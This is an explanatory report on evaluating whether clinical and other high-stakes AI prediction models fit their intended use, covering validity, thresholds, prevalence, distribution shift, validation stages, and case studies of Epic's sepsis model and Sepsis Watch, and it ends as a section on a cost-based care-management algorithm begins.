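# Measuring whether an AI system is fit for a sensitive use such as healthcare, credit or employment

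## What it means for an AI system to fit its use

Hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a scan, a loan or an interview. Such a system usually takes facts about a person, such as test results, a repayment record or a CV, and returns a score, a category or text that somebody then acts on. Developers test their systems before selling them, often with good results, but those results come from particular people, records and working habits, and the buyer's may differ. Each buyer therefore needs to ask whether the evidence about the system holds for the people it assesses, the decision it makes and the way it works.

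Whether an AI system fits its use depends on more than the model, the trained mathematical part that turns inputs into outputs. The system also includes the software that supplies the records, the rule that turns a score into an alarm, and the screen on which staff read it. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The system's intended use is the stated task, users, population and setting for which the provider offers it.

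An AI system can only be judged fit for a stated use. Suppose two hospitals buy the same model, which estimates from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have lung cancer. One uses it to sort the queue for a radiologist, who reads every X-ray by the end of the day. The other uses it to send low-scoring patients home without anyone reading their X-rays. The model's error rate is the same at both hospitals, but when it gives a low score to a patient with a tumour, the radiologist at the first hospital still reads the X-ray a few hours later, while a patient at the second may die as a result. The second hospital should therefore require better test results before using the model.

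Exam designers reached much the same view decades ago. They hold that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces this position to the psychologist Samuel Messick and to the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. A mathematics exam can be good evidence that a pupil has learned this year's syllabus but poor evidence that the pupil will make a good engineer.

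### Construct, internal and external validity

Construct validity concerns whether a score or label measures what its users think it measures. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, imagine an employer whose model predicts how long people stay in a job. Managers read a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, the managers may be wrong about the applicant's diligence, because people also leave over bad conditions or for a better offer. Construct validity is easier to establish for diabetic eye disease, because the disease leaves visible marks on the retina and ophthalmologists can grade the same photographs that the model receives. A measure can fail by leaving out part of what it should cover or by including something irrelevant, as when the quality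 of an applicant's microphone affects their score for a spoken interview.

A study has internal validity if the relationship it reports is real in the setting studied and not produced by something else. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. (The AUROC, which medical papers often call the c-statistic, is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures from patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it dropped to 0.52. Little of the model's performance seems to have come from detecting the fracture itself.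 The original test could not have exposed this, because the developers had split one set of X-rays at random into training and test images, and the same scanners supplied both.

External validity concerns whether a finding carries over to other people, places and times. Van Calster and colleagues also report on a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers checked in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected AUROC in a new hospital ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could fall between 0.23 and 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model might see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

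### From a score to a decision

A score has no effect until somebody attaches an action to it. The usual way to do this is to set a decision threshold, a cut-off at which the score leads to an alarm, a refusal or an invitation. The threshold divides people into flagged and unflagged. A true case is a person with the condition or outcome that the model predicts, whether or not the system flags them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Of these measures, PPV best matches the position of a doctor or loan officer, who sees that a person is flagged but does not know whether that person is a true case.

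A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on which mistake does more harm. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. The clinicians considered a missed obstruction especially harmful, so the team set the threshold to aim for 90% sensitivity. In the first test, the model reached 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity, so it also flagged almost a third of the unobstructed kidneys.

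The AUROC summarizes how well a model ranks people across all possible thresholds. It is useful for comparing models, but a hospital can't work out from it how many false alarms a ward will get. It also doesn't depend on whether the predicted probabilities are right. Halving every probability a model gives leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

The property lost in that exercise is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among people whose predicted risk is 10%, about one in ten should have the predicted outcome. Van Calster and colleagues describe a clinic that offers a biopsy to every man whose risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overstates risk, many men will have unnecessary biopsies, however well the model ranks them. Calibration also tends to deteriorate sooner than ranking. Models for predicting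 acute kidney injury, built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, kept an AUROC of roughly 0.75 up to 2012 but increasingly overstated the risk.

### One model, two hospitals

Prevalence, the share of a population that has the condition or outcome, strongly affects what a flag means. For example, a hypothetical model warns of a dangerous complication with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. The complication develops in 7% of patients at a specialist hospital and 2% at a general hospital.

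| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist hospital (7%) | General hospital (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 70 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 42 | 12 |
| True cases missed | 28 | 8 |
| Non-cases | 930 | 980 |
| Non-cases flagged (false alarms) | 112 | 118 |
| All patients flagged | 154 | 130 |
| PPV | 27% | 9% |

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

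The two hospitals get about the same number of false alarms, because most patients at both do not have the condition. But the specialist hospital gets 42 true alarms and the general hospital gets only 12. Staff therefore answer between three and four alarms for each real case at the specialist hospital, and about eleven at the general hospital.

The model is unchanged, but its alarms now support different decisions. A treatment with unpleasant side effects might be worth starting on a 27% chance of trouble but not on a 9% chance. Nurses who find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven may also start to ignore the alarm, and then its measured sensitivity hardly matters. The general hospital could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more than the eight cases it already misses. The hospital has to find out from its own patients whether any threshold makes the model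 useful.

### Three ways the data can change

A difference in prevalence is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to develop and test a model and the data it receives in use. Shift that develops over time after deployment is called drift. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, P(X) describes how common different inputs are, P(Y) is the prevalence, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a person with given inputs.

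In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. A lender that launches a phone app may attract younger applicants with short credit histories. A given history carries the same risk as before, but the model learned from few short histories, so its estimates for them may be poor.

Kwong and colleagues found that the inputs had changed when they tested their kidney model on new patients. They used shadow deployment, which means running a system on live cases while hiding its outputs from those who decide. Medical papers often call this a silent trial. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney, obstructed or not. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, so that figure alone would have hidden the failure. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructions were on the right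 side, so the team added age and side to the model, but that barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Although the model now ranked kidneys much better, its specificity at the chosen threshold was still only 32%, meaning it wrongly flagged 68% of unobstructed kidneys.

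**The prevalence changes.** P(Y) differs while P(X|Y), the way cases and non-cases look, stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an infection that becomes more or less common while infected people have the same features in both datasets. By Bayes' rule P(Y|X) must then change too, so the fixed P(X|Y) is the distinguishing feature of this kind of shift. It also makes it easy to correct the scores with a short calculation. In the invented example, a well-calibrated risk of 30% at the specialist hospital becomes about 10% at the general one.

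Patient populations seldom differ only in prevalence. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The models also ranked patients somewhat better at the cancer centres, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 against 0.85 to 0.93. A hospital that corrected a model only for prevalence would still get somewhat inaccurate predictions, because the patients also differed in other ways.

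In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), changes, so the same inputs now go with a different risk. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) considers one cause, differences in standards of care between hospitals, for patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the liver. In hiring, a model might have learned that people with long commutes soon quit. If the employer then allows work from home, the same commute no longer predicts much.

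EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital around heart surgery, is a well-documented medical case. Records of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland show that the death rate fell from 4.1% in 2001 to 2.8% in 2011, while EuroSCORE's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. So patients' recorded risk factors had worsened, which raised the predictions, but surgery and aftercare had improved enough to reduce deaths. The AUROC showed no steady decline over those ten years.

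The remedy depends on which kind of shift has occurred. If the inputs have changed, the software may need repair or the model may need more data on the new group. If the prevalence has changed, the probabilities may need adjusting. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, developers may need fresh outcome data and often a new model. Some shifts also take longer to notice than others. A bank can compare this month's applications with last year's straight away, but it may wait years to learn who defaulted. A section below covers methods for catching such changes early.

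### The usual order of evidence

No single study settles all of this, so evaluators normally work through a sequence. Medicine has the most developed version. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, sets out six stages, and with local validation added they look like this:

1. A retrospective test, on stored records kept out of training, can show that a model has found a pattern beyond the cases it learned from, but not that the pattern exists anywhere else.
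2. External validation, on data from a place or period that played no part in building the model, can show that its performance survived one move, but not that it will survive the next.
3. Local validation, on data from the very site of use, can show how well the scores fit that site's own people, but not how the system copes with live and incomplete records.
4. Shadow deployment can show how the system performs on live cases, but not what people will do with its outputs, since nobody making decisions sees them.
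5. A prospective study in which staff do see the outputs can show how they follow, override or ignore them, but without a fair comparison group it cannot show that the system improved anything.
6. A randomised trial, which uses chance to decide who gets the system and who gets the usual procedure, can show that the system changed an outcome on average, but not that it would do so in another setting or for an outcome nobody measured.
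7. Monitoring after deployment can show that performance is slipping, but often not why, and it comes too late for the people already affected.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much external validation is worth. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing it with local validation before every deployment and at intervals afterwards. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and that many models rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. If a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. They cite the sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, which performed much worse elsewhere than in the company's own results. Van Calster and colleagues share the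 worry but recommend testing in many places and then locally as well.

The milder view seems better, mainly because a small hospital may have too few patients for its own validation study. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that such a study needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. That means roughly 1,400 to 2,900 patients at a prevalence of 7%, and 5,000 to 10,000 at 2%, which a small hospital may not see in years. Such a hospital has to rely on results from elsewhere, and a range of results from many sites is far more informative than one favourable study. Both groups would agree that "validated" on its own is close to meaningless. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take the word to mean approval for clinical use.

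Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found wide variation in how hospitals run shadow deployments and no clear guidelines for them. A buyer who hears that a product passed a shadow deployment should ask what the testers measured. The Toronto team checked file formats, subgroups and the time each prediction took, and found that file formats mattered most.

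Randomised trials are the strongest evidence that a system makes a difference, but their results are easy to overstate. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries save doctors time. Randomisation cannot show whether those summaries kept the clinical meaning if nobody measured it. Likewise, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis tests the model together with the clinicians who corrected its mistakes, so a good result does not justify removing the clinicians.

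A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer sees the work only of the people it hired. Hospitals mostly avoid this problem, known as selective labels, because they can follow the patients their model did not flag and see who fell ill. A hiring model can therefore look excellent when tested on past employees but remain untested on the kind of applicant the firm has always rejected. Shadow deployment does not help much, since the old procedure still determines whose outcomes are observed. Better evidence would probably require accepting some people whom the usual rule would reject, which costs money and needs safeguards.

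Few products have gone through the whole sequence, even in medicine. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main result was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three had a main result such as survival, serious illness or daily functioning. The search relied largely on links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some trials, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion.

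The law explains part of this. Most of these devices reached the market by a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing product but no new trial of whether patients benefit. The EU AI Act legally requires testing of high-risk systems. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends testing in conditions like those of actual use, but its guidance is voluntary. Mukundan and colleagues go further, proposing that providers show what a system can do and deployers justify using it locally, in a written "Validity Case" discussed in a later section.

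Evidence from after deployment is thinner still. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met its criteria, few of which monitored a system in live use. Part of the difficulty is that a system's success lowers its measured accuracy. If a model correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the doctors act in time, the patient recovers and the record shows a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues see no simple solution, because nobody observes what would have happened without the warning.

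## Epic's sepsis model: one product tested in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs look like those of many other illnesses, so hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to a large share of US hospitals, sells a sepsis model that runs within it. The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Because hundreds of hospitals use the same model, researchers have tested it in many of them, and the results show how much a model's performance can depend on the hospital and the method of testing.

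### The first version

Epic released version 1 in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters (emergency department visits or hospital stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations, and only 12% of those flags were correct, but it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

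Doctors had also spotted many of the same patients without the model. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert might have helped.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came largely from what each side counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had labelled patients as septic from billing codes, which differ between hospitals and departments, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list among the likely reasons for its poor results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who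 ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis could therefore raise the score of a patient who was already getting the right treatment. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, which removed much of the model's apparent predictive ability.

Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis but did not accuse the company of a calculation error. His objection concerns construct validity, as discussed in the previous section. The label recorded when staff recognised and billed for sepsis, but a hospital buys the model to catch cases its staff have not yet recognised.

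A later test in Houston found the same weakness in the timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments, where the alert appeared 7,183 times. The patient had sepsis at some point during the stay in 31.4% of the encounters with an alert, but sepsis began within six hours of the alert in only 7.6%. Among the patients with sepsis, half of the alerts came after it had begun.

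*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, pooled outside tests of five Epic tools. It covered 22 studies, 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65, while the best of the five, which predicts deterioration on the ward, reached 0.79. The sepsis model was also one of three whose results fell below the range Epic had published. Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair objection to judging the current product by the 0.65 figure, because the review's search ended in August 2025, before the main study of version 2 appeared. The figure is still relevant to the more than 100 health care organisations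 that, by Epic's count, were running version 1 that month.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. The new version uses a large set of small decision trees instead of the original formula, and it can be adjusted to each buyer's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model on local data before switching it on. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection (a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics) and a rise of at least two points on an organ failure scale. To compare the sites fairly, they used the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each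 site.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per true warning, four-hour window | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

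Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Both were tested on the same patients, because version 1 was still running silently at all four sites. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The independent results for version 2 also agreed this time with the developer's AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Still, version 1 at its best site ranked patients slightly better than version 2 did at Michigan, so the hospital mattered about as much as the version.

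The thresholds are probably the most useful finding for a buyer. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, even though Epic's software had tuned the model for both hospitals. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Tuning evidently does not put the scores of different hospitals on a common scale.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but only the third-best PPV, because so few of its patients had sepsis. Its false alarm rate was about a third of OHSU's, but sepsis was also less than a third as common there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU, and MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, its PPV would have been about 50%.

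The high AUROC may partly reflect patients who were easier to rank by risk. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted about five hours or less, and ranking a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle raises a model's AUROC. Wong and colleagues found that the model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops in patients already in hospital is harder to predict, and the two sites made up solely of specialist referral centres, Michigan and OHSU, had the lowest AUROCs.

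The researchers calculated the PPVs of 13% to 26% by treating each encounter as one prediction, so an alert counted as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. They also judged every 15-minute score separately, counting a high score as correct only if sepsis began within four hours, and the PPV fell to between 2% and 4%. Extending the window to 12 hours raised it to between 3% and 5%. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold at 8 a.m. on Monday, stays there, and she develops sepsis at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The first method counts one correct alert, while the second, with the four-hour window, counts 16 correct scores and 176 false alarms.

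Both figures are correct, but they suit different uses. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist for a team to review once can plan with the per-encounter figures. The four-hour figures are closer to what a nurse would experience if each high score triggered a new pop-up. Most hospitals would mute repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues found that muting them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

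The study also excluded some sepsis patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score. They made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, sensitivity drops from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The PPV stays the same, since these patients set off no alerts. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of prediction, because there is little to predict when a patient is septic almost on arrival. But a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients will get a warning should use the lower figures.

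The alerts themselves may also have made the model look more accurate, an effect that is harder to quantify. Staff could see the alerts during the study, and the definition of sepsis depended on what staff ordered. An alert might have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, and a false alarm would then have been counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the switch, so the effect was probably small. They did not study whether patients lived longer.

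### Three definitions and two ways of counting

Two other studies from 2026 avoided this problem by using shadow deployment. They also show how much the conclusion depends on the evaluator's choices.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained version 2 of Epic's model on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. They then ran it silently on 198,494 new encounters and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the usual choice in research and the one used to train Epic's model. The federal agency that runs Medicare uses its own definition, SEP-1, to judge hospital quality. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention created the third, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis across the country.

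| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns depend on the threshold, which for Sepsis-3 was the one that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. More than a fifth of all encounters reached it. SEP-1 gave the best ranking and the longest warning, but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, mainly because it classifies fewer than half as many patients as septic. A hospital that buys the model to improve its Medicare results should therefore test it against SEP-1, and one that wants earlier treatment has to decide which definition best matches the patients its doctors would want to treat. Studies that use Sepsis-3 can also differ in how they measure organ failure. Wong and colleagues used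 the full SOFA scale, which draws on lab results, while a study at Tufts used a short bedside version.

Dutta and colleagues also give the best evidence that patients who are easy to classify raise the AUROC. About two thirds of their encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters. For predictions over the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so the overall figure overstates how well the model performs in intensive care.

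The Boston team then repeated on version 2 a test from an earlier study by Kamran and colleagues, in which version 1's AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than guessing, when only scores from before treatment counted. Version 2 still performed well under Sepsis-3 when the team kept only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Wong and colleagues had found a much smaller drop with a similar check, 0.02 at most. So version 2 seems to add something to what clinicians already know, but how much is uncertain.

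The Tufts study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), evaluated version 2 of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations. Scoring the model once per hospitalisation gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Scoring every prediction separately gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

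Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by patient overstates the model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, the evaluator takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which is only possible with hindsight, and ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. At Tufts, the model also had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

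The Tufts team's AUROC of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found when they too judged single predictions over four hours. The lack of tuning can't explain much of this gap, because the untuned model did about as well as the tuned ones when scored by patient. The more likely reason is that the Tufts team calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, while Wong and colleagues appear to have pooled all the hours. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so in a pooled analysis a model can raise its AUROC by scoring new arrivals above people who have been in hospital for days. The hourly method is stricter because it removes this advantage, and it matches the situation of a nurse comparing patients who arrived at the same time.

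At Tufts, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when the researchers muted a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, which muted the alerts that would have come at the right time. A hospital should therefore test the model with its muting rule switched on.

### A model that did travel

Sepsis Watch is the main example of a sepsis model that has performed well outside the health system that developed it. Duke University trained it on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across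 the four sites and was about the same for Black and white patients.

The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The study covered only the first 36 hours of each encounter and only patients admitted through an emergency department, where Epic's model also does best. It used stored records, and its researchers were mostly from Duke, with some from a company called Cohere Med. Its definition of sepsis also differed from Sepsis-3, so its AUROCs can't be compared directly with Epic's.

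The PPVs follow the pattern seen at MetroHealth. At 60% sensitivity they ranged from 16% to 24%, and the lowest was at the site with the highest AUROC, a standalone emergency department where only 1% of encounters involved sepsis. The number of alerts again depended on the threshold. At the largest site, the model produced 147 alerts a day with a PPV of 2% at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, it produced 29 a day with a PPV of about 20% and still caught 84% of cases. Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial on site, so even a model that performs well across hospitals needs some local testing.

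### Whose patients should the test use?

The two versions of Epic's model are now used as evidence in the dispute over external and local validation. There is a strong case for keeping external validation as the standard, because it revealed weaknesses in version 1 that the developer's own figures had not. Youssef and colleagues instead favor local validation. They see Epic's decision to tune version 2 to each hospital as an admission that a single model for everyone was never realistic. They propose recurring local tests that would begin with a hospital's past records and a silent run, and data from the silent run would then be used to tune the model. In the published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), they add that staff at different hospitals act differently on the same recommendation, which no test on another hospital's data can measure.

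If Michigan had relied on the version 2 results from the other three health systems, it would have expected a PPV between 20% and 26% and chosen a threshold between 29 and 37. It actually needed a threshold of 14, at which its PPV was 13%. The other systems' results correctly indicated that version 2 beat version 1, so they were good enough for choosing between products but not for setting up the alarm, and on that point Youssef and colleagues are right.

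Their proposal has two weaknesses. The first is that small hospitals see too few cases. The Boston study included two critical access hospitals, the US category for small rural ones. In five and a half months, the two together saw 102 patients with sepsis under Sepsis-3, just above the minimum of 100 in the rule of thumb from the previous section, but only 19 under SEP-1. At that rate, they would need almost two and a half years to reach 100 SEP-1 cases between them. Even a little local data may help to adapt a model, as Youssef and colleagues argue, but a hospital with 19 cases still can't tell whether the adapted model works. Valan and colleagues also point out that tuning takes expertise, staff and computing power. Small hospitals would probably do better to pool their data with similar ones nearby, as these two could within a larger group.

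The second weakness of recurring local validation is that later rounds will usually be less trustworthy than the first, because a hospital can easily run a silent test only before it switches the alerts on. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that Duke's alerts may prompt treatment of patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining has to allow for this. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic versions silently, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care.

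A third approach keeps external data but measures how closely the outside patients resemble those the prediction model was trained on. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, train an autoencoder on the original patients. This neural network compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs similar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error measures how unusual a new patient is. If the prediction model will be used on the original population, the evaluator reweights the outside patients to match that population and checks whether performance recovers. If it will be used at the new hospital, the evaluator keeps all the outside patients but reports results for familiar and unfamiliar ones separately.

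The researchers tried this with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure, using data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. They built the model on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test site. At four of the five, the model performed worse in ordinary external validation than in internal testing. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of these four, which suggests that the model was sound and the patients were different. At the fourth, most of the gap remained, so something other than the recorded patient characteristics probably caused it. At every hospital, the errors were larger for unfamiliar patients.

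This is a useful way to diagnose a disappointing result, but the evidence for it is limited so far. Each hospital had fewer than 100 deaths, and each patient group within a hospital had even fewer. The main measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and tends to be worse where deaths are more common. If the unfamiliar patients were also sicker, even a perfectly calibrated model would show some of their larger error.

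Youssef and colleagues had raised a more basic objection to such approaches in 2023. They wrote that no validated measure of similarity between populations exists and that two hospitals with similar patients may still work very differently. For example, the share of sepsis patients without a usable score from Epic's model was three times as high at Michigan as at Emory. Wong and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how quickly hospitals draw and process blood, which matching patients by age and illness would not reveal. Comparing patients is most helpful when a hospital's own result is much worse than the published ones and the hospital wants to know whether its patients are the reason.

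### What US hospitals must do, and what they do

Federal law puts the main duty of disclosure on the software company. The US health department's technology office finalized the HTI-1 rule in December 2023. Since the start of 2025, the rule has required companies that sell certified health record software to give users standard information about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, the training data and any external validation. The rule sets no minimum accuracy and does not require hospitals to read the information or test the tools. In December 2025, the same office proposed removing the disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in its certification rules.

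A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, with a compliance date of May 2025, required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from the decision tools they use. A hospital could comply without measuring how many sepsis cases its alerts miss.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance. They urge hospitals to ask how the vendor tested a tool, check that it suits the hospital's own patients, and monitor it once it is in use. Wong and colleagues give similar advice for Epic's model and add that hospitals need a routine for handling false alarms, such as a bedside check by a nurse.

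Many hospitals have not tested their models in this way. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that had higher operating margins or built their own models were more likely to have done these checks, so the hospitals that rely most on a vendor's figures often have the least capacity to check them.

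## A care programme algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A hospital can test a model on its own patients and still miss a serious fault if it compares the scores with the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the standard demonstration. It examined a commercial algorithm used to choose patients for extra care. Hospitals wanted to know which patients would have the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted which would cost the most. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records, and outsiders have rarely had such good access to a commercial product.

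### What the algorithm decided

The algorithm selected people for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to reserve them for the patients who will benefit most. The large academic hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and it prompted doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

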